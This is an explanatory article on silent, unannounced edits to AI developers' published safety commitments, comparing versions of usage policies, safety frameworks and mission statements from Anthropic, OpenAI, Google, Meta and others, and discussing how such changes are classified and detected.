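# Unannounced changes to AI companies' published safety commitments: why they happen and how they are detected

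## What counts as a silent edit to a safety commitment?

Companies that build large AI systems publish safety policies on their websites. Some are promises about the company's own conduct, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and others are rules for customers. The companies revise these policies, often every year, and usually publish some account of what they changed. A silent edit is a change that this account does not identify, or one for which the company gives no account. The term describes the public record and does not imply a motive.

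Much of the vocabulary in this section comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study of how AI developers have rewritten their safety policies. Zhu presents the study as the first systematic measurement of the practice, so its categories are one researcher's, and some involve judgement calls.

### The pages and what they promise

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a company's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who submits inputs to the Claude models. It also serves as an indirect promise by the company to everyone else that it will forbid certain harmful uses and enforce the ban. Terms of service are the contract between the company and the user. The two can overlap. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate the usage policy, so an edit to the policy also changes what consumers have agreed to.

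A safety framework is an AI developer's standing policy on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. In it, the developer sets thresholds of dangerous capability, commits to testing whether a model has crossed one, and states what it will do if so. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Developers write these documents for the public, and regulators and auditors consult them to learn what a developer has promised.

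Lists of voluntary commitments gather the pledges a company has made to governments or jointly with other companies. Anthropic publishes such an overview, arranged by subject, and invites policymakers and the AI community to comment on it. The overview also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the same promise appears on two pages, and an edit to either can leave the other out of date. Finally, a mission statement describes a company's purpose to staff and investors as much as to the public. It usually contains no threshold or deadline, so it is hard to breach, and it consists of little besides its wording.

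On these pages, a commitment is a statement in which a company binds itself, strongly or weakly, to a practice. Under Zhu's grammatical test, the subject of the sentence must be the company or one of its officers, and the verb must either commit ("will", "intend", "may") or describe a standing practice in the present tense. "We test every model before release" is therefore a full-strength commitment, even though it doesn't explicitly promise anything. Definitions, descriptions of risk and reports of past tests do not count. A usage policy contains few commitments by this test, because most of its sentences impose duties on customers, but a company that drops a prohibition from one has still changed what it told the public it would not allow.

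### What an edit can look like

The table gives an example of each form of edit. Most come from Zhu's collection, but Rijo (2026) reported the dropped list item in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, and the removed name is hypothetical. Companies announced some of these changes at least in part, so the examples illustrate only the forms of edit.

| Form of edit | Example |
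|---|---|
| Deletion | Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. |
| Softer wording | A safety case (a written argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" became "may be updated if deemed necessary". |
| Dropped list item | Anthropic's 2025 usage policy classed automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use; its 2026 list has no such entry. |
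| Removed number | Google DeepMind defined a threshold by AI progress speeding up "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", then by a speed-up from "historical rates". |
| Move to another document | Anthropic's commitments on security audits left the Responsible Scaling Policy and survive, in looser form, in a separate compliance framework. |
| Same-label replacement | By late March 2025 Meta had swapped its framework for a different text, still numbered 1.1, that covers fewer models. |
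| Withdrawn old version | Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the first three are no longer on the portal that hosts it. |
| Removed author's name | A company takes a departed researcher off a framework's list of contributors. |

Many edits change nothing important. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under an unchanged label, and most of the differences were as minor as a respelled surname, a new dash or a repaired font. Zhu defines a change as material if it alters at least one of six things: the scope of the commitment, the threshold or trigger that activates it, who has to act, how strongly the words bind, what the company will disclose and to whom, or what consequence follows. The most binding wording is "must", "will" and the plain present tense, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend"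 and "encourage". The removal of the name in the table would not be material unless that person also had a duty under the policy, though a reader might well want to know who no longer vouches for the text.

Zhu treats a list introduced by "including" as fixing the scope of a promise, so that dropping an item is material, but treats a list introduced by "for example" as only illustrating a promise that stands without it. DeepMind's removal of the "2x" figure fits this rule poorly, because the figure was worded as an example and Zhu still codes the edit as a weakening. The loss of the 2020–2024 baseline is probably a better reason for that coding, since anyone can check against those years, whereas "historical rates" could refer to almost any period.

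### Degrees of notice

Companies document their revisions in varying detail. Zhu sorted nineteen pairs of successive framework versions by how completely the company accounted for the changes. Five pairs, all Anthropic's, had the most complete form, a redline, which is a marked-up copy that shows every word added or deleted. Six had the next most complete, an itemised changelog, which lists changes one by one. Four had only a narrative announcement, typically a blog post that describes the revision in prose. The remaining four, all from Elon Musk's company xAI, had no account of the changes.

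Even with a redline, readers must work out which changes matter, because it marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise. The redline Anthropic published for version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy contains fifteen marked passages. Six are editorial, and the other nine make up five material changes. For two of those five, Zhu found no statement from Anthropic of whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

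A page can carry a new date and a new changelog entry without identifying a particular change. The date shows only that something changed, and the entry often describes a whole class of changes. For example, Microsoft's framework once committed the company to discuss improvements to the document every six months, and the 2026 version changed that to at least every twelve. The changelog describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader can tell that the interval changed but not that it doubled. Similarly, DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in the revision that removed the number and the dates from one of them.

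Zhu classes a material change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. The change is partially announced if the account refers to the commitment or its class without giving the direction or substance, and Zhu puts both the Microsoft and the DeepMind edits in this category. The change is silent if an account exists but refers to neither the commitment nor its class. A line such as "refined processes" is too general to count. An employee's remark in a personal capacity doesn't count either, since only the company's own publications form the account.

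Zhu puts revisions that the company gave no account of in a separate category, because there is nothing to compare the text with, but they are also silent edits under the definition given at the start. Partial announcements are harder to classify. Zhu counts them as silent under a strict reading and as disclosed under a lenient one. The choice makes a large difference to the silent revision rate, which is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify.

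### Silent, weakened, concealed

A change to a safety commitment raises three independent questions: whether the company announced it, whether it weakened the commitment, and whether someone meant it to go unnoticed.

Meta weakened one of its safety commitments, but not silently. Its first framework ruled out the external release of a model that reached the "high" risk threshold. The 2026 version permits release if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and Meta's changelog records the switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

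Anthropic's usage policy provides the reverse case, a silent edit that did not weaken a rule. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), posted that August, offered "a summary of some of the changes" and covered cyberattacks, political content, law enforcement and consumer-facing uses in high-risk fields. It did not mention weapons, but Digitpatrox's *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* compared the two policies and pointed out that the weapons rule had changed too. The old rule barred the use of Claude to make or distribute weapons, explosives and dangerous materials in general. The new one also names high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic non permette di sviluppare armi con Claude*. The old wording arguably covered all of these already, so the edit either left the rule unchanged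 or tightened it.

Two versions of a text and a changelog cannot show that a company meant to conceal a change. That would take other evidence, such as an internal message or testimony from someone who helped draft the text. The employee who writes the changelog may list only what the team set out to change and overlook the rest. Zhu therefore judges silence by what outsiders can see and does not infer intent from it, even when a change reflects badly on the company.

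### An announced revision

Anthropic's 2026 usage policy update is an example of a change made with notice. In *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), posted on 8 October, the company published the new text thirty-five days before it was due to take effect on 12 November. The company described most of the changes as clarifications. For instance, a new section on deceptive campaigns brought together rules that had been scattered across the parts on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The post also listed revised requirements in areas such as health and finance, new controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions, and a rule against abusing the models.

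The new policy page links to the previous version, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), two versions further back, is still online under a notice that a newer document has replaced it. Anyone who doubts the summary can therefore compare the texts, which is no longer possible for the early versions of Anthropic's compliance framework.

Rijo compared the 2025 and 2026 policies. The older one allowed Anthropic to suspend a customer "if we learn" of a violation, while the newer one allows it if "we suspect" one. The newer policy also drops a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, presented Anthropic as tightening its election policy ahead of the American midterms. Both accounts can be right, because a single revision can tighten some rules and loosen others.

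Press coverage focused on the rule against cruelty to chatbots, as in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. The law firm Marks & Clerk complained in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that this focus risked hiding changes that matter more to businesses. An announced change can therefore go unnoticed, but it is not a silent edit. A company can also announce a revision without identifying every change in it. A post that summarises a long policy may leave out individual clauses, as Anthropic's did in 2025, and only a clause-by-clause check can show whether it has.

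### Why an unidentified change matters

Revision is not suspect in itself. A company that still used its 2023 rules would be applying them to systems nobody had in mind when writing them. Anthropic writes in its Usage Policy that "We will update our policy as our technology and the associated risks evolve", and it has followed a fairly regular routine. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) appeared on 10 May for changes due on 6 June, and the 2025 update also gave a month's warning. Rijo counts five versions in force since September 2023. Safety frameworks can change faster. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026.

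A web page shows only its current wording unless the company adds a history of changes, so a reader who arrives after an unmarked edit will assume that the current text has always been the company's promise. Customers and journalists are in this position by default. Zhu observes that auditors are too, because an auditor who checks a developer's conduct against the current framework treats every silent change as part of the baseline, and will find a company in compliance with a promise that it has quietly made easier to keep. To detect the edit, a reader has to compare the page with an old copy, either one they kept or one from a web archive.

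Silently strengthening a commitment also misleads readers, though less seriously. Someone who mistakes the 2025 weapons rule for the original will think Anthropic spelled out its ban on nuclear and biological weapons from the beginning, and may judge the company's 2024 conduct by wording it had not yet written.

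## Which promises on company websites have been changed or removed without notice?

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on military use from its usage policy. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, and by early March, Anthropic had removed a set of commitments to the White House from its website. OpenAI also cut every mention of safety from the mission statement it files with the IRS. In three of these four cases, the company commented on the revision but did not mention the part that outsiders later objected to.

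### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among its examples. The replacement policy told customers not to harm themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons, but did not mention the military or warfare. The Intercept first reported the deletion two days later, in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. The change had gone mostly unnoticed until then, according to The Information, a technology news site.

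OpenAI acknowledged that it had rewritten the page, describing the new version as "clearer" and "more readable". But the rewrite changed much of the wording and formatting, and that description could apply to any of the changes. Under Zhu's rules, it is too general to count as notice of this one.

Niko Felix, a spokesperson for OpenAI, gave The Intercept two explanations. In his first email, he wrote that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. He argued that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. He declined to say whether it ruled out all military use, saying only that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or breach the security of a system.

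In a later email, Felix wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue certain "national security use cases that align with our mission". He gave the example of a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said the goal of the update was "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions". This email is probably the statement on military use that The Intercept received after publication and added to its article on 16 January.

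In its second email, OpenAI gave a reason that it had left out of the first. It did not need to drop the ban to make the page more readable, since "no military use" was already plain. But the ban did prevent a project with DARPA, or at least made one awkward to discuss. OpenAI itself therefore connected the edit with military customers, and outsiders usually learn less than this about why a company makes such a change. The email still doesn't show that anyone wanted the public to miss the deletion.

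The edit's practical effect is harder to judge. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support military operations, as long as the work didn't directly involve developing weapons. The Information gave helping analysts interpret data and writing software as examples of such work. Heidy Khlaaf, engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, argued that the old text ruled out military uses entirely, while the new one stressed compliance with the law, which permits a good deal of military activity. She was concerned because language models are often inaccurate, and she expected their errors in warfare to cost civilian lives.

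The old ban on military use may not have restrained much. In 2023, The Intercept reported that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban. The outlet also found signs that American military personnel were already using some of the custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform for paperwork. Even so, customers and critics could quote the ban to OpenAI until the company removed it on 10 January.

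In October 2024, OpenAI published a post on its approach to AI and national security. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) cites the post for its reference to "ethical standards".

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google wrote its AI Principles in 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme. The privacy group EPIC recounts in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google did not renew the contract and pledged not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights.

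Google listed these promises under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". Newsio's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025) quotes their wording. Google said it would not pursue weapons, or any other technology whose main purpose or use was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

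On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), a section on "responsible development and deployment" took the place of the old one, and in it Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The new section describes the care Google will take over whatever it builds, instead of naming things it will refuse to build. The change is material in Zhu's terms because it alters the scope of the commitment.

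It is less clear whether Google announced the change. EPIC wrote that Google "announced an overhaul" of the principles, and Google published a blog post about them the same day. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI development, guided by values such as freedom and equality. But according to an AFP report in Daily Sabah, *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025), it did not mention the old promises. For *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) compared the live page with screenshots of the earlier one. When they asked Google for comment, a spokesperson sent them only the blog post.

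If AFP described the post correctly, someone who read only the post would learn that Google had new principles, but not that it had withdrawn its pledge on weapons. That makes the deletion silent by Zhu's test, which is based on what a reader can learn from the company's own account. A defender of Google could reply that anyone who hears of new principles will look for what has been removed, and that a company cannot expect to hide a change to a page it is publicising. This argument has some merit, since WIRED reported the change on the day Google made it, according to EPIC, while OpenAI's deletion took two days to surface. But Google's notice exposed the deletion only because some readers remembered the old pledge or had kept a copy of it.

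AFP's report, which Fortune also published as *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), pointed out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks before the change. The timing alone is weak evidence that one led to the other.

### "Safely" in OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual return called Form 990. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, collected the wording from all nine of OpenAI's returns. The years in the table are those the returns cover.

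| Year covered | Mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | To "advance digital intelligence" for the benefit of "humanity as a whole", free of any need to make a financial return. OpenAI wants to help the world build "safe AI technology", spread its benefits widely and evenly, and "openly share our plans and capabilities". |
| 2018, 2019 | The sentence about openly sharing plans and capabilities has gone. |
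| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity". |
| 2021 | The mission is now to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence". OpenAI will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself, where it had wanted to help the world build it. |
| 2022, 2023 | The AI that OpenAI builds is now to be AI that "safely benefits humanity". |
| 2024 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Everything else has gone. |

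Gioino's list contains six wordings of OpenAI's mission, and therefore five changes, although she writes that it changed six times. The word "safely" appears only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier filing as she claims. The phrase "safe AI technology" did appear in every return before the last. The headline about one lost word therefore understates the edit. OpenAI removed a reference to safety that dated from its first return, the statement that it was free of any need to make money, and the aim of spreading the benefits evenly.

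The 2024 return became public in November 2025. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice the new wording, and Gioino's report followed in February 2026. By then OpenAI had restructured. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, and Microsoft held 27%.

OpenAI had discussed its changing mission when it announced the restructuring. It wrote that it had rephrased the mission to the sentence now on the tax form, and that it had planned to achieve this "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can). It explained, "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal." This was a partial announcement at best, because readers would learn that OpenAI had reworded its mission but would also see "safe AGI" in the explanation, and would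 have no reason to suspect that the tax form omits that part.

Ebrahim takes the edit as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He also makes a narrower and stronger point, that boards will be hard to hold to account for safety if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. The tax form is poor evidence that OpenAI has stopped caring about safety, because its website still describes its mission as requiring progress in "capability, safety, and positive impact" together. But a mission differs from a web page because a nonprofit's directors are there to pursue it. Even so, "safely benefits humanity" was so vague that a board could have defended almost any decision under it.

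The sentence that OpenAI dropped from its 2018 return was more concrete than the word "safely", because an outsider could have checked whether the company was openly sharing its plans and capabilities.

### Anthropic's White House commitments

The Anthropic case differs from the others because the company put the text back. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others agreed with the Biden administration on voluntary commitments, including testing models for security before release, investing in cybersecurity and developing ways to watermark AI-generated content.

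In November 2024 Anthropic published a web page tracking these and other pledges. Its policy chief described it as an effort to "walk the walk when you talk the talk", according to *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024), which counted 72 promises on the page from the previous sixteen months.

A few months later, the 2023 commitments were missing from the page on Anthropic's website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed this out in posts on X. The missing text included promises to share information across the industry about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), published on 6 March. A separate set of White House commitments, on sexual abuse through AI-generated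 images, was still there.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in the thread, "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion". He added that the company was working on a fix and continued to follow the commitments. People of Color in Tech took him to mean that the removal was unintentional. His mention of a fix suggests the same, but he did not explain how the text disappeared.

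Anthropic did restore it. In the version of the page dated 28 August 2025, the 2023 White House commitments are fourth in a closing list of eight. The body of the page describes the company's practices one by one, with notes under most of them naming "related commitments". These notes repeatedly cite a G7 international code of conduct and pledges from a summit in Seoul, but they never cite the White House commitments, either in this version or in the one from July 2026. Readers can therefore see that Anthropic acknowledges the commitments, but they have to work out which practices are meant to fulfil them.

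The same page gives some support to Clark's claim that nothing of substance had changed. It describes how Anthropic shares information about risks with other companies and governments, and it mentions research on discriminatory outputs, the two subjects the Midas Project had reported missing. Both appear under other agreements, which fits Anthropic's note on the page that its pledges overlap considerably.

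OpenAI's ban on military use existed in its usage policy, so deleting the words ended the rule. Anthropic's page was only a copy of the 2023 commitments, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). That document describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In September 2023, a second group of companies signed a similar text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), and said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. If the first group had the same intention, a company could not end its commitment by editing its own website. President Trump's revocation of the Biden administration's executive order on AI did not end the commitments either, because the companies had made them separately and voluntarily.

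The removal still mattered, because Anthropic had presented the page as the place to check its promises. Someone who read it in early March 2025 without knowing the history would have concluded that Anthropic had made no such commitments in 2023. Customers and officials would have had little reason to look for the original on an archived government website.

### Smaller edits to the same page

Anthropic's page now links to archived copies for each half-year since January 2025, and Anthropic also keeps a copy from 19 November 2024, before the removal. Half-yearly copies can miss changes, since a company could remove an entry and restore it between two of them. The page gives the date of its latest update but doesn't list changes, so readers have to compare the texts. The table compares Anthropic's versions of 28 August 2025 and 23 July 2026.

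| Subject | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by outsiders | Outside testers use the models with "zero data retention" settings, so that Anthropic does not store the content. | They use these settings "when eligible". |
| Political misuse | Anthropic evaluates risks from "campaigning, lobbying, and election related misuse". | It evaluates risks from "election related misuse". |
| Watermarking | "We continue to work across industry and academia" on the subject. | "We have worked" on it, and "are preparing for compliance with applicable laws". |
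| Training data | Anthropic is adopting measures to keep out child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. | It filters "some of our datasets" for child sexual abuse material and applies "other safety filters". |
| Suppliers | Anthropic applies "inspection and control measures" to its supply chain. | Suppliers must follow a code of conduct, and those handling Anthropic's data must undergo independent security audits. |

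The first row shows the clearest weakening. In August 2025 Anthropic described a standing practice without exceptions, which is a full-strength commitment by Zhu's grammatical test. Adding the words "when eligible" allows exceptions, and the page does not explain what makes a test eligible. There may be a good reason for the change, such as features that cannot run without storing data, but an outside tester whose questions touch on dangerous subjects would still want to know about the exception.

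The other rows are less clear-cut. Anthropic's August 2025 usage policy update covered political content, so the removal of "campaigning, lobbying" may only bring this page into line with rules the company had already announced. Anthropic replaced voluntary work on watermarking with preparation to comply with the law, which is a weaker promise but perhaps a better indication of what it will do. It now describes its training data measure as in use rather than under way, but describes it more narrowly. The new rules for suppliers strengthen the commitments, as do some other changes on the page. For example, Anthropic now commits to publishing reports on the risks of its models every three to six months.

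All five are silent edits, since the page gives no account of them. None is nearly as serious as the deletion of a ban on military use. But they are probably more typical, because a page that describes dozens of practices needs constant updating, and a routine update can include a new two-word qualifier.

### Labels and authors' names

A company can also change how a post is labeled without changing its text. Wilfley and colleagues studied the language of 424 articles on OpenAI's website and checked some older copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They found that OpenAI first filed its 2023 post "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "Safety & Alignment" but now lists it only under "Safety". In AI research, "alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

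Wilfley and colleagues read the new label as a sign of how OpenAI wants the public to see its work. That is possible, but companies also relabel many posts at once for routine reasons when they reorganise their websites, and one example is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The change is not material because the label committed OpenAI to nothing. However, readers who browse posts by subject will no longer find this one under alignment.

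A company can remove an author's name from a page just as easily. Wilfley and colleagues could not have detected this in their study of OpenAI's website, because they excluded lists of contributors and acknowledgements from the text they analysed. They also collected the articles as they stood in 2025, so if OpenAI had reworded a 2019 post before then, their yearly word counts would have included the new wording under 2019. Finding a removed name requires a copy of the whole page saved before the change, including the credits, which most text analysis discards.

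## What has changed unannounced inside the safety frameworks?

Companies rarely hide that they have revised a safety framework. They publish a new version with a number and a date, and most summarize the changes. But a framework contains dozens of separate commitments, and one of them can change without appearing in the summary. The summary can even make such a change harder to notice, because a reader who sees a list of changes is likely to assume it is complete. When OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it listed twelve changes. Zhu compared that version with the first and counted 42 material changes.

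### OpenAI's twelve-item changelog

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases", so that outsiders could help test what its models could do. In the second version, Zhu found only a weaker clause on third-party evaluation. According to a critical blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the clause applies "If we deem that a deployment warrants" such an evaluation. OpenAI did not mention external or government access in the changelog or in the post announcing the revision.

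The critical blog post identified another lost promise, from the first version, that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit OpenAI's risk evaluations. The post called the new wording "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. If that is right, the edit did not end any audits, but it removed a sentence that anyone could have quoted to show that OpenAI was breaking its word.

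The second version also adds an exemption in footnote 6. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that reach either of two thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Under the footnote, a model derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This covers models that are fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose), distilled (trained to imitate another model) or quantised (compressed by storing their numbers less precisely). The exemption makes sense for quantised models, which are rougher copies of the original, but it is riskier for fine-tuned ones, because further training can add abilities the original lacked. Zhu found no mention of the footnote in the changelog.

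Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this off its list of changes. In the old framework, OpenAI did promise to evaluate "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", meaning copies it had deliberately trained towards a harmful use, to learn what an attacker could get out of the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found nothing in the new text about how OpenAI would draw out a model's abilities during testing, and added that OpenAI had ignored the promise about fine-tuning anyway. The texts therefore support Adler, except that the old promise concerned copies made for testing and did not clearly oblige OpenAI to test every fine-tuned model it released.

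The changelog did include one of the most contentious changes. Item 11 says OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the clause could give companies good incentives but would be easy to use as an excuse. The inclusion of this item is evidence against the view that OpenAI used the changelog to hide unwelcome changes, but thezvi still warned readers not to rely on the list because it was "incomplete".

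OpenAI also dropped "unknown unknowns", a category for dangers that nobody had yet identified, and critics disagreed about whether the loss mattered. Thezvi considered preparing for such dangers the whole point of the framework. The other critic was glad the category was gone, saying that it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-2 applied to 2023 models, and ASL-3 was the next level up. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

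Version 2.0, from October 2024, changed what happens if a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready. Anthropic will "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, may approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes Anthropic's announcement that it was maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

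A reader of that sentence would have concluded that the promise to pause still stood, which was partly true. The temporary measures had to provide "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard. Version 2.2 also still contained a commitment that "we will pause training" if a model matched the abilities of one that required security not yet in place. But pausing, previously the standard response to falling behind on safety, was now one of several options. Zhu's conclusion that the promise was silently weakened is fair, though the change was smaller than the two quoted passages alone suggest.

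Anthropic did explain another weakening in the same revision, in two sentences that said what had changed, in which direction and why. Version 1.0 required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six. The company said the old schedule had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* judged six months fine for the time being.

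In version 2.0, Anthropic also promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". Taken literally, that promise means a silent edit to a later version would breach the policy.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and so on up the scale, so that it would always know what the next level of danger looked like before building a model at the current one.

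On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. A journalist pointed out that the policy then in force, version 2.2, did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. They now stood for increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and Anthropic no longer had to define the next one in advance. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is getting close to a threshold, but version 2.2 did not include these for ASL-4.

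Anthropic could also have argued that it had not yet reached ASL-3, because it applied the protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold. But the promise was meant to have the next definition ready in time, and a company would need that definition once it could no longer rule out ASL-3.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic announced that it had dropped the promise. The journalist found no explicit mention of it in the version history on Anthropic's website, but later added that a redline linked from the same page covers the change. Zhu lists only a changelog inside the document for the October 2024 revision, and dates Anthropic's first redline to version 2.2, in May 2025. A redline of version 2.2 would not mark an edit made seven months earlier, but it might reproduce the document's changelog, which would make the two accounts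 compatible. If so, Anthropic recorded the change in a marked-up copy of a later revision, where few readers would look for it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that references to the ASL-4 standards disappeared from Anthropic's policy in 2026 and that the company had never clearly defined them. Anthropic's explanation was that specifying safeguards for more advanced models so far ahead was "overly rigid".

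### A security change eight days before a release

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. The old standard required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by its own employees. The new one no longer required protection against employees who already had access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic disclosed the change in a published redline, gave reasons for it and described it as minor.

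A critic still objected that Anthropic had not said how many employees had this access. If they included everyone who worked directly with the weights, the exception could cover much of the technical staff. The change also came just before Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, which suggested to the critic that its defences fell short. The critic acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep.

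Anthropic argued that theft had little to do with the risks ASL-3 addressed. One of those risks was that a model would help amateurs build a weapon, and amateurs are unlikely to steal the weights. The critic replied that other people might steal a valuable model for other reasons, and it could then spread to anyone.

Another commentator defended late changes in general, arguing that a company often understands a risk best shortly before it has to deal with it, and may then reasonably decide that a lower standard is enough. The critic replied that outsiders are supposed to be able to comment on a safety policy before the company applies it. If nobody has time to react to a change, announcing it gives the public little more influence than not announcing it, though this doesn't show that the new standard was too low.

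### What version 3.0 explained and what it left out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, from February 2026, no longer has this language. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The new version is also structured differently. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

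The company was open about all of this. It explained the revision in more than 14,000 words, by Zhu's count, arguing mainly that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, cites the revision as evidence that companies can change their policies more openly.

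But the account covered the pause much better than it covered the rest of the document. Zhu found 27 material changes that the account did not identify at all. One was the deletion of a promise to "maintain a list of capabilities that we think require significant investigation". Williams and Freund separately noticed that cyber operations had disappeared from the policy, which may be the same edit. In version 2.0, Anthropic had said that cyber operations required "significant investigation", so it probably belonged on the list.

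Williams and Freund add that the new policy drops radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. They suggest Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to lead to catastrophe. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, but its framework still lists nuclear and radiological dangers as subjects for research, so readers can see how their status changed.

Other changes were partly announced. Version 2.2 required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic said it would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but did not mention that it had removed the compute trigger. Assessments now follow a schedule, so a sudden jump in a model's abilities may not prompt one.

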